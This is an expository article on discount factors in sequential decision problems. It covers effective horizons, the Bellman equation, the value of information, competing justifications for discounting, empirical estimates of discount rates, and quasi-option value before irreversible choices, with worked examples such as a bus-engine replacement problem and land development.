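# Discount factors and the value of waiting for information

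## What a discount factor does to a stream of costs

A discount factor, usually written γ (gamma), is a number between zero and one that multiplies the weight of a future cost or reward once for each step of delay. Future costs count almost as much as present ones when γ is near one, and for almost nothing when it is near zero. Economists, engineers and computer scientists use discount factors for sequences of decisions over a long time, such as when to replace a machine, how much to save, or how long to keep testing before choosing. Economists mostly take γ to describe a person's impatience, while engineers often choose it for mathematical convenience. In both cases, it also determines how much a decision maker will pay, or how long they will wait, to learn something before acting.

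### A decision at every step

Mathematicians model such problems as Markov decision processes. At each step the decision maker finds the system in some state, chooses an action, and incurs a cost that depends on both. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. It can use only what the decision maker knows at the time, so a farmer's policy may depend on yesterday's rain but not on tomorrow's.

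*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) uses one small example throughout, a simplified version of the bus engine problem that the economist John Rust studied in 1987. An engine is either good or worn, and each period a manager keeps it or replaces it. Keeping a good engine earns 1, and the engine has a 50% chance of wearing out. Keeping a worn engine earns 0.2, and it stays worn. Replacing an engine loses 0.5 and guarantees a good one next period. If the cost of each choice is how far its reward falls short of 1, the most a period can earn, then keeping a good engine costs 0, keeping a worn one costs 0.8, and replacing one costs 1.5.

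The discounted total of a policy is the sum of its expected costs, each multiplied by γ once for every step of delay:

C = E[c₀] + γE[c₁] + γ²E[c₂] + … = Σ γᵗ E[cₜ]

Here cₜ is the cost at step t, E stands for the expected value, and the present is step 0. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) uses this form, in which the best policy has the smallest total. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025), a tutorial, uses rewards instead, so the best policy has the largest total. (Reinforcement learning is the branch of computing in which a program finds a policy by trying actions and seeing what rewards follow.) Changing the sign and replacing "smallest" with "largest" converts one form to the other. The shift by 1 in the engine example doesn't change which policy is best either, because it changes every policy's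 total by the same amount. It could change which is best if some action could end the process early, because policies would then differ in how many steps they run.

The effect of delay depends on whether the amount is a cost or a reward. At γ = 0.9, putting off a cost of 1,000 by one step saves 100 in present terms, while putting off a reward of 1,000 loses 100. The same impatience therefore leads people to seek rewards sooner and put off costs.

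### Geometric weights and the effective horizon

If each step of delay multiplies a cost's weight by the same factor γ, a cost at step t has weight γᵗ. The relative weight of two steps therefore depends only on the gap between them. For example, step 8 counts γ³ times as much as step 5, and step 108 counts γ³ times as much as step 105.

The weights have a finite sum, S = 1 + γ + γ² + …. The terms after the first add up to γS, so S = 1 + γS and therefore S = 1/(1−γ). This sum is the effective horizon: a discounted cost of 1 at every step forever has the same total as an undiscounted cost of 1 at each of 1/(1−γ) steps. The half-life is the delay at which the weight has fallen to one half. It solves γᵗ = 1/2 and equals ln 2/(−ln γ) steps.

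| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Half-life (steps) | Steps that hold 99% of the weight | Weight today of a cost of 1,000 due at step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 | 0.03 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 366 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 905 |

Discount factors that look similar can give distant costs very different weights. Raising the factor from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the weight of a cost at step 100 by nearly 14,000.

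The effective horizon is only a rough measure of how far ahead a decision maker looks. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control of Rotating Detonation Engine* (2026) gives the usual rule of thumb that γ = 0.99 takes about 100 future steps into account, but about 37% of the total weight lies beyond step 100. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps needed to cover all but a chosen share ε of the weight. For geometric weights, this number is ln ε/ln γ, rounded up, and it is the same whichever step one starts counting from. The table's fourth column uses ε = 1%.

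A discount factor can also apply to past amounts. In *Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons*, Kumar and Yeoh (2025) discount what each person has already received from a program that allocates resources, so that older amounts count for less. If nobody receives more than u in a step, each person's discounted total never exceeds u/(1−γ), however long the program runs.

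### Changing the length of a step

A discount factor γ applies to a step of a particular length, so it must change when the step length does. If the manager starts deciding twice as often, two half-steps must shrink a cost as much as one whole step did, so the new factor is √γ, and 0.9 becomes about 0.949. In general, a step of length Δ, measured in old steps, has the factor γ^Δ. A yearly factor of 0.95 therefore becomes about 0.9957 a month. The equivalent discount rate per unit of time is r = −ln γ, and a cost at time t has weight e^(−rt). Costs that build up continuously, such as rent, need scaling too, since half a step brings half the cost.

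*An Idiosyncrasy of Time-discretization in Reinforcement Learning* (De Asis and Sutton, 2024) gives the example of a robot that takes a reading every 30 milliseconds. A discount factor of 0.5 per second sounds extremely impatient, but for this robot it is about 0.98 per step. Someone who shortens the step and leaves γ alone unintentionally shortens the horizon in real time. The detonation-engine study avoided this by fixing the horizon in physical time, T, and setting γ = 1 − Δ/T, where Δ is the step length. With a step of 10 time units and a horizon of 100, γ is 0.9. The exponential formula gives e^(−0.1), about 0.905, and the two formulas agree more closely as the step gets shorter.

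The standard discounted sum gives the first cost its full weight, even if that cost arrives only at the end of the step. When steps are equal in length, this multiplies every policy's total by the same constant and doesn't affect which policy is best, but when they are unequal, it can change the best policy. De Asis and Sutton compared the standard sum with one that begins discounting immediately, using a simulated robot arm whose time between decisions varied at random. They used 100 runs for each of three average step lengths. After tuning, the sum that discounted immediately never did worse, and its advantage grew with the length of the steps.

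### The Bellman equation

Geometric weights have a further use, which is to turn an endless problem into a one-step problem. Take γ out of everything after the first term, and the total becomes c₀ + γ(c₁ + γc₂ + …). The bracket is a discounted total of the same kind, starting one step later. Now let C*(s) be the smallest expected total that any policy can reach from state s. Whatever the decision maker does first, they can do no better afterwards than act in the best way from the state in which they land. Hence

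C*(s) = min over actions a of { c(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) C*(s′) }

where P(s′|s,a) is the probability of moving from s to s′ after action a, and the sum runs over all the states s′ that could come next. In words: the best total is the cost now plus γ times the best expected total from the next step, for whichever action makes that smallest. This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman, who set out the method in a book of 1957. The date appears nowhere in it, because with a constant γ the problem tomorrow looks just like the problem today.

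For the bus engine at γ = 0.9, suppose the manager keeps good engines and replaces worn ones. Then C(good) = 0.9 × (½C(good) + ½C(worn)) and C(worn) = 1.5 + 0.9 × C(good), which solve to 4.66 and 5.69. Keeping a worn engine for one more period would cost 0.8 + 0.9 × 5.69, or 5.92, so replacing it is cheaper. Replacement costs 0.7 more now but lowers later costs, so whether it is worthwhile depends on γ. Solving the same equations for other discount factors gives a threshold of about 0.61, below which the manager keeps running the worn engine forever.

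If no step costs more than c, a discount factor γ below one keeps the total finite, at no more than c/(1−γ). At γ = 1, a policy that costs 1 at every step and a policy that costs 2 both have infinite totals, so comparing totals does not show which is better. The lecture notes *Optimal and Learning Control for Autonomous Robots* (2017) give this as the reason for choosing a factor below one, though comparing the average cost per step also avoids the problem. If costs grow without limit, a factor below one may not be enough. For example, if they grow by 2% a step, the total is infinite even at γ = 0.99, because 0.99 × 1.02 is more than one.

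The discount factor also makes the equation solvable by repetition. We can start with any guess at the total for every state, put it into the right-hand side to get a new guess, and repeat. Suppose two guesses differ by at most d in any state. The cost now is the same for both, and averaging over next states cannot widen their largest difference. Taking the cheapest action cannot widen it either, because if no action's cost differs by more than d, neither does the lowest cost. The update multiplies future costs by γ, so the new guesses differ by at most γd. Since one of the two guesses could be the true answer, which the update leaves unchanged, each update multiplies the largest error in any guess by at most γ. David Blackwell proved this in 1965 in a very general setting, and also proved that with finitely many actions some best policy depends on the current state alone. *Handling Control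 System Optimality* (2026) similarly describes the cost of a single fixed policy as the limit of repeatedly applying that policy's own update.

The computation takes more updates as the discount factor γ approaches 1. Chi and colleagues bound the number of updates by the effective horizon times the logarithm of the ratio of the starting error to the acceptable error. In the engine example, Rawat needed 6 updates at γ = 0.5 to come within 0.01 of the right values, 59 at 0.9 and 847 at 0.99. The choice of action settles much sooner; at γ = 0.9, the calculation gave the right action in both states from the second update onward, while the values were still far off.

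### Beliefs and the value of information

So far we have assumed that the manager can see the engine's condition. Often the decision maker cannot see the state and has to work from a belief, meaning the probabilities they give to the unknown facts. They update this belief on new evidence by Bayes' rule, which reweights each possibility in proportion to how probable it made the evidence. The Bellman equation still holds with the belief in place of the state, so the total is the expected cost now plus γ times the lowest expected total from the belief that the next evidence will produce.

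Suppose the gauge that shows the engine's condition fails for one period, and the manager believes the engine is worn with probability p. Keeping the engine has an expected total cost of 4.66 if it is good and 5.92 if it is worn, while replacing it costs 5.69 in both cases. The manager should therefore keep it unless p is above about 0.82. At even odds, keeping it has an expected total cost of 5.29. If a mechanic could reveal the condition first, the manager would keep a good engine and replace a worn one, for an average cost of 5.17. The difference, 0.12, is the value of information, which is how much better a decision maker expects to do by choosing after a signal than without it.

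Suppose the manager has a noisy sensor instead of the mechanic, and its reading moves the manager's belief from 0.5 to either 0.4 or 0.6. The manager learns something about the engine but keeps it either way, so the sensor is worth nothing. A signal has value only if some reading would push the belief across 0.82. The value of information also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.5, the manager keeps the engine in either condition, so the mechanic's answer is worth nothing, while at γ = 0.99 it is worth 0.15.

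Information usually has to be paid for before it saves anything. Suppose a test costs 100 today and is certain to avert a cost of 1,000 at step 100. The test is well worth buying at γ = 0.99, where the discounted saving is 366, but not at γ = 0.9, where it is about 0.03.

artint.info's *The Value of Information and Control*, part of an online textbook on artificial intelligence, gives the general rules. The value of information is never negative, because the decision maker can always ignore what they learn, and it is zero if the same action is best whatever they observe. In the textbook's umbrella example a person with only a weather forecast can expect a score of 77, and one who knows the weather can expect 91, so no forecast, however good, is worth more than 14 on top of the first. The rule that free information never hurts applies to someone who is free to disregard it. *Information Avoidance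 and Overvaluation in Sequential Decision Making under Epistemic Constraints* (2021) limits it to agents without external constraints, and adds that the value of a signal today depends on which signals will arrive later. The mechanic was worth only 0.12 partly because the gauge would be working again the next period.

### When earlier news is worth having

Suppose a signal could arrive at step 3 instead of step 7. The decision maker could still wait until step 7 to use it, so any policy available with the late signal is also available with the early one. The lowest expected total discounted cost is therefore no higher with the early signal. For it to be strictly lower, some action between steps 3 and 6 has to depend on the signal. Otherwise, the actions, the expected cost at each step and the total are all unchanged. The weight γᵗ depends on when a cost occurs, not on when someone learns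 about it.

In the textbook's fire-alarm problem, information is worth more when it arrives earlier. Someone hears a report of an alarm, can check for smoke at a cost, and then decides whether to call the fire service. Learning whether anybody tampered with the alarm is worth 1.3 just before the decision to call, but 1.7 before the smoke check, because it can then also help decide whether to check.

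People sometimes want to learn an outcome sooner even when they can't act on the information. Ergin and Sarver (2015), in *Hidden actions and preferences for timing of resolution of uncertainty*, imagine an employee who may get a large promotion some years from now. Learning early is useful if the employee can save less or borrow in the meantime. If the employee has no savings and no credit, the discounted sum assigns no value to learning early. Kreps and Porteus (1978), in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory*, built a model in which such an employee can still care when the news comes, and showed that no single utility function on the payoffs can represent that kind of preference. The discounted expected total is the special case of their model in which the timing of information doesn't matter in itself.

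It is unclear how common the preference for early news is. *Time consistency, temporal resolution indifference, and the separation of time and risk* (Kubler, Selden and Wei, 2026) cites an experiment by Meissner and Pfeiffer in which roughly 40% of subjects were indifferent to timing. It also cites a calculation that consumers in one well-known model of asset prices would give up about 30% of their lifetime consumption to have all risk resolved early, even with no practical use for the knowledge. That figure is hard to believe. Ergin and Sarver suggest that some of the apparent taste for early news reflects actions economists cannot see, such as mental preparation or a choice of house. If not knowing does cause discomfort, a modeller can still keep the discounted sum by adding a cost for each step the decision maker spends in doubt.

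## What the discount factor stands for

The manager in the engine example replaces worn engines if γ is above about 0.61 and otherwise runs them forever, so the choice of γ needs a reason. Economists and engineers give four: people prefer good things sooner, the process may end before later costs arrive, money earns a return in the meantime, and a factor below one makes the mathematics easier. The arithmetic is the same for all four, but the reasons differ in which costs γ applies to, whether anyone can change γ, and what evidence bears on its value.

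### A preference for the sooner

Early economists explained saving and spending by several motives. In 1834, the Scottish economist John Rae listed concern for one's heirs, self-restraint, the uncertainty of life and the excitement of immediate pleasure. He thought danger explained why "Sailors and soldiers are prodigals." Paul Samuelson combined all these motives into a single constant discount rate in his 1937 article *A Note on Measurement of Utility*.

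His aim was not to explain impatience, as Fievet (2021) shows in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*. He wanted to measure utility, the satisfaction a person gets from each level of income. He imagined someone who receives a sum of money at the start of a period and spreads the spending over it, while the unspent part earns interest at a rate r. If this person discounts utility at a rate π and seeks the largest discounted total, their spending x at time t satisfies

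U′(x) = λ e^((π−r)t)

where U′(x) is the utility of a little more spending and λ is a constant. If interest exceeds the discount rate, U′ falls over time, which means that the person spends more later. If the two rates are equal, spending stays level. An experimenter could therefore vary the interest rate until spending was level, and read off the person's discount rate.

Samuelson kept the discount rate constant "for simplicity" and ended by discussing the "serious limitations" of his analysis. He thought it "completely arbitrary" to assume that people maximise a discounted sum of satisfaction, in which satisfaction at each moment depends only on spending at that moment. He also denied that the sum measured anyone's welfare. Economists soon used it anyway, both to describe behaviour and to advise governments. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*,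 attribute this largely to the model's simplicity and its resemblance to compound interest.

Whether it is reasonable to prefer something merely because it comes sooner is a separate question. Some economists argued that a person without this preference who could earn interest would put off all consumption forever, because waiting would always bring more. Frederick and colleagues object that this assumes the person lives forever and hardly tires of consuming more. They find the philosopher Derek Parfit more persuasive. He argued that people share fewer hopes and plans with the person they will be in thirty years than with the person they will be tomorrow, so they may reasonably care less about the more distant self. Frederick tested whether people who expect to change more also discount money more, and found no relation. That counts against Parfit's idea as an explanation of behaviour, though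 Parfit had offered it as a justification.

### Koopmans's postulates

Almost everyone seems impatient to some degree. *The Koopmans Axiomatization*, an online account of the economist Tjalling Koopmans's work, remarks that calling impatience a mere preference does not explain why it is so regular. Koopmans tried to derive impatience from conditions that do not mention it. In *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience* (1960), he considered choices between programs, each of which lists what a person consumes in every period of an endless future. He assumed that small changes in a program make small differences, that the first period matters, that periods do not complement one another, that a best and a worst program exist, and that preferences are stationary.

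Koopmans did not state exactly which programs a person must be able to compare, and his conditions turned out to put a ceiling and a floor on utility. Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, repaired this by requiring preferences only over programs with a finite discounted total. Their version rests on two main conditions:

- **Independence.** How a person trades today's consumption against tomorrow's does not depend on what they will consume afterwards.
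- **Stationarity.** If two programs begin with the same consumption, dropping that first period and moving everything else one period earlier does not change which program the person prefers.

The remaining conditions are more technical. The person can rank all the programs consistently, the first period matters, and small changes to a program make only small differences to how good it is. Every program is as good as some constant program, and changes far enough in the future cannot reverse a definite preference. Bleichrodt and colleagues proved that a person meets all these conditions if and only if they rank programs by a discounted sum of utilities, with a single γ strictly between zero and one.

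The geometric weights come from stationarity. Given independence, the value of a program is a sum with one term per period. Suppose a person values a unit of utility next year as much as γ units this year. Putting the same first year in front of every program shifts this trade-off to the second and third years, and stationarity requires the rate to stay at γ. Each further year therefore multiplies the weight by γ.

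The discount factor γ must be below one because every program has to be as good as some constant one. If all years counted equally and utility equaled income, this condition would fail for an income of 10 in the first year and 20 in every later year. Compared with a steady 19, this program loses 9 in the first year and gains 1 in each later year, so it is ahead after ten more years. Compared with a steady 19.9, it is ahead after a hundred more years. It is therefore better than every steady income below 20 but worse than a steady 20, so no steady income is equally good. Weights that grew over time would fail in the same way. With γ = 0.9, the later gains over a steady 19 add up to exactly 9, so the program is worth a steady 19.

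Impatience then follows. Anyone who prefers 20 to 10 would rather receive 20 this year and 10 next year than the reverse, since the first order is better by (1−γ) × 10. This result requires an infinite future, so someone planning for forty years can weight every year equally without contradiction. Someone who thinks each of infinitely many years matters equally can reject the condition about constant programs.

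Koopmans proved impatience only for some broad classes of programs. Epstein (1983), in *Stationary Cardinal Utility and Optimal Growth under Uncertainty*, extended the conditions to gambles over programs and proved impatience for all of them. In his model the discount rate can still vary with how much a person consumes. To make it constant, he also had to assume that choices between gambles on the first two periods do not depend on what comes later.

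Stationarity is easy to test. A person with a constant discount factor γ per day prefers 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30 days if γ is above 100/110, or about 0.909. The same threshold applies to the choice between 110 dollars tomorrow and 100 dollars today, because only the one-day gap matters. But many people choose the 110 dollars in the first case and the 100 dollars in the second. Models of present bias allow for this by dropping stationarity and putting extra weight on the immediate present.

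People's choices also violate independence. Frederick and colleagues describe an experiment in which most people wanted a dinner at a fine French restaurant in one month rather than two. When the experimenters paired the French dinner with a dinner at home in the other month, most people wanted the French dinner second. The two questions offered the same choice to anyone who would have eaten at home anyway.

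### A process that may end

Suppose the manager is not impatient, but the factory may close. After each period it stays open with probability γ and closes permanently with probability 1−γ, whatever the engine's condition and whatever the manager does. The cost at step t occurs only if the factory has survived t times, which has probability γᵗ. Survival is independent of the engine, so the expected cost at step t is γᵗE[cₜ]. Over all steps, these costs add up to the discounted total from before. Every policy therefore has the same total in both models, and the same policy is best. The effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), is the expected number of periods before the factory closes.

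If γ is the probability that a process continues for another step, it can be estimated from how likely the process is to last a given time. *Economic Model Predictive Control as a Solution to Markov Decision Processes* (2024) considers a plant that decides once an hour and has a 70% chance of still running after 20 years. Twenty years is about 175,000 hours, so γ^175,000 ≈ 0.7 and γ ≈ 0.999998. A factor of 0.99 per hour would describe a plant with an expected life of 100 hours, or about four days.

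The equivalence holds for expected totals, but it can fail for other objectives. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (2018) gives an example in which the objective also depends on how far a walker's moves depart from a reference pattern, and the two models take different forms. The models also differ in risk. With a cost of 1 per step and γ = 0.9, the discounted total is exactly 10. If γ is instead the chance of continuing, the total averages 10 but has about a 12% chance of exceeding 20, which matters to someone who can't afford more than that.

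A hazard also differs from impatience because people can often reduce it. Suppose a business earns 1 a month and has a 10% chance of failing each month, so its expected total earnings are 10. A safety measure that halves the risk raises this to 20, so the owner should be willing to spend up to half of the monthly income on it. An owner whose business is sure to survive, but who discounts by 0.9 out of impatience, should pay nothing for it.

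If the model includes only costs of 1 a month, the same safety measure doubles the expected total from 10 to 20, so the policy with the lowest expected cost is to let the business fail. The modeller has to add the cost of failure itself. Leaving it out didn't matter when the manager couldn't control the hazard, because the eventual closing cost was the same under every policy.

The hazard also lowers the value of waiting to learn. At γ = 0.9, if a report takes seven periods to arrive, there is only a 48% chance that the factory will still be open by then. If the decision maker does not know the size of the hazard, the weights are no longer geometric. *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) derives a discount rate that falls with delay from this uncertainty.

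### What money earns elsewhere

If money earns 5% a year, about 614 set aside today will pay a bill of 1,000 in ten years. Anyone who can save at that rate should therefore discount payments by a factor of 1/1.05, or about 0.952, per year, even if they are perfectly patient. Two people who can both save and borrow at 5% should value future payments alike, even if one is more impatient. The more impatient one will borrow to spend sooner.

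This reasoning works because people can move money through time, which they can't do with pain. A person who expects a month of severe pain in ten years can't avoid it by suffering for eighteen days now. If a treatment will be on sale by then, the interest rate applies to its price, because money saved today can pay for it. Any pain the treatment doesn't relieve keeps its full weight unless there is another reason to discount it. Governments face the same question on a larger scale when they weigh costs now against harm to later generations.

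*Why wait?* (Tannira and Bettencourt, 2026), a study of waiting across biology, economics and machine learning, groups returns with other cases in which the standard for judging a reward changes over time. Inflation makes a fixed payment buy less. In a growing population, an offspring born later is a smaller share of the whole, so natural selection discounts later births at the rate of population growth plus the parent's risk of dying first.

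### Mathematical convenience

Many engineers and computer scientists discount because it keeps totals finite and makes the Bellman update converge, the two advantages described earlier, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists. They make no claim about tastes, hazards or markets. In machine learning, γ is often a setting that the designer adjusts.

Choosing γ for convenience gives no reason to trust a conclusion that changes with γ. If the manager's consultant picked 0.5 because the calculation finished quickly, the optimal policy under that factor would be to run worn engines forever, at a cost of 0.8 a period. Replacing them costs 1.5 about once every three periods, or 0.5 a period on average, so the convenient factor would raise the long-run cost by 60%. The 2024 paper on control argues that treating discounting as a device for keeping sums finite gives no insight into what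 the factor means.

### Reading γ from choices

If γ stands for a preference, a single choice between money now and money later isn't enough to measure it, because different reasons can lead to the same choice. Suppose someone takes 100 dollars today over 110 in a year. They may value next year at less than 91% of this year, think there is more than a 9% chance that the later payment will never come, or have a bill due today that carries a 15% late fee. These reasons can also combine. A person who weights next year's wellbeing at 0.95 and has a 5% chance of not living to enjoy it has an overall factor of about 0.90.

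Even perfect data on choices between single payments would not determine γ. Fievet contrasts Samuelson's method with a 1982 result by Peter Fishburn and Ariel Rubinstein. Suppose a person ranks an amount x at time t by the score γᵗu(x), where u is a positive utility. Squaring every score leaves the ranking unchanged, and the squared score is (γ²)ᵗu(x)². A person with γ = 0.9 and utility x therefore makes the same choices between single payments as one with γ = 0.81 and utility x². Choices between sequences of payments can distinguish these two people, because each adds up the scores before comparing. This is why Bleichrodt and colleagues could prove that γ is unique, but most experiments offer a choice between two single payments.

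Frederick and colleagues collected 42 studies that estimated discount rates. The yearly rates ran from −6% to infinity, and the range did not narrow as methods developed. The estimates below, from their review, show how much the rate depends on the choice researchers studied.

| What people chose between | Discount rate per year | γ per year |
|---|---|---|
| States of health, over delays of a day to ten years | 0% | 1.00 |
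| Safer jobs and riskier, better-paid ones | 1% to 14% | 0.99 to 0.88 |
| Cheap and efficient air conditioners | 17% to 20% | 0.85 to 0.83 |
| Cheap and efficient refrigerators | 45% to 300% | 0.69 to 0.25 |
| Sums of money within a month | 159% to 5,747% | 0.39 to 0.02 |

Some of the variation comes from how researchers word the question. When asked what sum in thirty years would be as good as 100 dollars today, people typically answered 10,000, which implies a yearly factor of about 0.86. When asked what sum today would be as good as 100 dollars in thirty years, people typically answered 50, which implies about 0.98. The size of the sum matters too. In one experiment people were on average indifferent between 15 dollars now and 60 in a year, which gives a factor of 0.25, and between 3,000 now and 4,000 in a year, which gives 0.75.

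Doubt accounts for another part of discounting. In a Dutch experiment in the review, Keren and Roelofsma offered people 100 florins now or 110 in a month, and 82% took the 100. When another group chose between a 50% chance of each payment, only 39% preferred the sooner one. Halving both chances halves both discounted values, so if people simply preferred to be paid sooner, the two groups should have chosen alike. Much of the appeal of the immediate payment seems to have been that it was certain.

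In the review's most striking example of a real choice, the American armed forces offered more than 60,000 departing employees either a lump sum or yearly payments. One group could have 22,283 dollars at once or 3,714 a year for eighteen years. At the 7% interest rate of the time, the yearly payments were worth more than 37,000 dollars, but more than half of the officers and over 90% of the enlisted personnel took the lump sum. They probably didn't doubt that they would be paid, because the government guaranteed the money. A need for cash is harder to rule out, since people without savings usually can't borrow at 7%. The evidence on whether people with lower incomes discount more is mixed. One study of air conditioners found an implied discount rate of 39% for households earning under 10,000 dollars and 8.9% for those earning 25,000 to 35,000, but a later study of a hypothetical energy-saving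 device found no effect of income.

A discount factor below one should make people put off a fixed cost, but in many studies a substantial share of people preferred to take a loss at once. Tannira and Bettencourt explain this by dread, a small cost for every moment spent waiting. With a discount rate of 5% and dread equal to 2.5% of the loss per unit of time, people appear to discount losses at only 2.5% over short delays. With dread at 7.5%, they would rather take the loss at once, and an observer who ignored dread would conclude that they had a discount factor above one for costs.

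*Why wait?* adds a more general reason why choices identify γ badly. Its rule is to wait as long as the reward grows faster than the discount rate, so only the difference between the two rates affects the decision. Someone who discounts at 8% and expects the reward to grow at 6% acts like someone who discounts at 4% and expects 2%. Uncertain growth has the same effect as slow growth. Suppose an investment grows by 5% a year on average, with yearly swings of about 20%, and its owner is fairly averse to risk (a coefficient of 3 in the paper's formula). The swings lower the effective growth rate by 6 points, to −1%, so the owner sells at once even with no impatience.

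Researchers measure discount rates in people and animals that are 10 to 100 times higher than the risk of death predicts. Tannira and Bettencourt suggest that uncertain rewards, missed opportunities and closeness to the minimum a person needs to live on make up the difference. In their retirement example, everyone faces the same risk of death, but better-educated workers should retire later because their wages rise for longer. An observer who looked only at retirement ages would think these workers were more patient. To get retirement ages between 62 and 67, however, they had to assume a yearly risk of death at 65 of 0.7%, below the 1% to 1.6% in life tables.

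The paper reports no new experiments, so it shows that these causes could produce the measured rates but not how much each contributes. It recommends that experimenters vary the growth, uncertainty and perishability of a reward separately from the risk of losing it. Few older studies did anything like this. In 1996, Chapman measured how much people valued different sums before calculating their discount rates, and the rates were substantially lower than those calculated from the money alone.

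## Waiting once for information before an irreversible choice

Waiting can improve a decision because the payoff may grow in the meantime or because the decision maker may learn something that changes what they do. Most real cases involve both, but growth is simpler, so we begin there.

### Waiting while a payoff grows

Suppose someone owns an asset that will bring R(t) if they sell it at time t, and they discount at a constant rate r. The present value of the sale is R(t)e^(−rt), which grows at the growth rate of R minus r. The owner should wait while R's growth rate exceeds r and sell when it falls to r. Tannira and Bettencourt base their retirement example on this rule and also apply it to when an animal should mature and when to extract a resource.

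A woodland that starts from nothing and adds the same amount of timber every year has a growth rate of 1/t in year t, which is 10% in year 10 and 5% in year 20. An owner who discounts at 5% should cut it in year 20, and one who discounts at 2.5% should wait until year 40. Someone who buys the woodland in year 25 and discounts at 5% should cut it at once. If the timber grew by 6% a year forever, an owner who discounts at 5% would never cut it, because waiting another year would always be worthwhile. Waiting and then cutting is best only if the growth rate starts above the discount rate and later falls below it.

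The rule is reversed for a loss, which is worth putting off while it grows more slowly than the discount rate. A debt of 1,000 that grows at 3% a year reaches about 4,480 after fifty years, but at a discount rate of 5% that is worth only 368 today, so the debtor never pays. Tannira and Bettencourt call this course "ruinous" and compare it to runaway personal and national debt. Whether it is ruinous depends on where the 5% comes from. If the debtor can earn 5% on the money, 1,000 set aside today would grow to about 12,180, more than enough to pay the debt. If the 5% is only impatience, the debtor sets nothing aside and owes more. A loss has a best time for payment only if its growth speeds up. If the debt's growth rate starts at zero and rises by one point a year, someone who discounts at 5% should pay in year 5.

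### Waiting for a signal

Now suppose the payoff doesn't grow, but a later report will reveal whether a project will gain 160 or lose 40. The two outcomes are equally likely, so starting now is worth 60 on average. An owner who waits for the report will start the project only if it will gain 160, so waiting is worth ½ × 160, or 80, before discounting. The owner has to compare this one-third increase in the expected payoff with the discounting over the wait.

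In general, if acting now is worth A and an informed choice n steps later is worth B at that time, the owner should wait only if γⁿB is at least A, or

γⁿ ≥ A/B

For the project, A/B is 0.75. If the report takes one step, the owner should wait if γ is at least 0.75. If it takes five steps, γ must be at least 0.944, and if it takes twenty, at least 0.986. Solving the inequality for n gives the longest wait the owner should accept, which is two steps at γ = 0.9 and 28 steps at γ = 0.99.

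If the amounts are costs, discounting favours waiting. Suppose a homeowner has to fix a leak and will learn its source next month. A repair based on a guess today costs 80 on average, and an informed repair next month costs 60. The homeowner should wait whatever their discount factor, because waiting makes the bill smaller and later. Repairing today could make sense only if waiting had its own cost, such as water damage.

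The inequality assumes that the owner cannot start the project now and cancel it when the report arrives. If cancelling were free, the owner would lose nothing by starting at once. Waiting for information is therefore most valuable before steps that are hard to undo.

### The value of an open choice

Two independent papers in 1974 showed that standard cost–benefit analysis leads planners to take irreversible steps too often, even if they don't mind risk. Planners usually replaced each uncertain future benefit with its expected value and went ahead if the total was positive. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the development of wild land. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, studied a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests.

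The model has two periods. In the first, a planner either develops a piece of land or preserves it, and development is permanent. If the planner preserves it, the same choice comes up again in the second period. Let d₁ and p₁ be the benefits in the first period from developing and preserving. Let D and P be the benefits in the second period, which the planner doesn't yet know. There are three expected totals to compare:

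- Develop now: d₁ + γE[D]
- Preserve now, and learn D and P before choosing again: p₁ + γE[max(D, P)]
- Preserve now, and learn nothing before choosing again: p₁ + γ max(E[D], E[P])

The last two differ only in the order of two operations. A planner who will learn takes the better option in each possible future and then averages. A planner who will not learn has to average first and then choose. The difference is the quasi-option value, which Arrow and Fisher named:

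quasi-option value = γ × ( E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P]) )

The quasi-option value can't be negative. In every possible future, the larger of D and P is at least as large as each of them, so its average is at least the greater of E[D] and E[P]. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gets the same result from Jensen's inequality, a general theorem about averages of curved functions. The quasi-option value is zero only if one option is never worse than the other, because otherwise what the planner learns could change the choice.

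For example, suppose development will bring 100 in the second period. Preservation will bring 300 if the land holds something valuable, which has probability 0.2, and 20 otherwise. Preservation is worth 76 on average, so a planner who will learn nothing more before choosing will develop and get 100. A planner who will first learn the value of preservation expects 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 100 = 140. At γ = 0.9, the quasi-option value is 0.9 × (140 − 100) = 36.

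Without learning, the planner should develop now if development brings more than preservation in the first period, but with learning it must bring at least 36 more. This 36 is the discounted expected regret from developing too early, because there is a 20% chance of having destroyed something worth 200 more than the development. Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, writes the amount this way and treats it as a tax. A planner who ignored learning but had to pay a tax of 36 to develop would make the right choice.

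Economists also use "option value" to mean the extra amount that risk-averse people would pay to be sure of having a good available later, which can be negative. The quasi-option value doesn't depend on risk aversion, and the planner in the example maximizes an expected total.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, apply the model to a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. Unlike ordinary corn, it grows back each year, and it resists several major viruses. Breeders might use it to produce cheaper corn, but developing its habitat could wipe it out. The paper assumes that preservation has a 25% chance of bringing any benefit, and that the benefit is at most 6.82 billion dollars. The expected future benefit is then 3.11 billion dollars for development and 0.76 billion for preservation. The option value is still 0.33 billion, so development should wait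 unless its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than 0.33 billion. The probabilities are invented, so the example shows only that an option value can be large even when the expected benefits strongly favour development.

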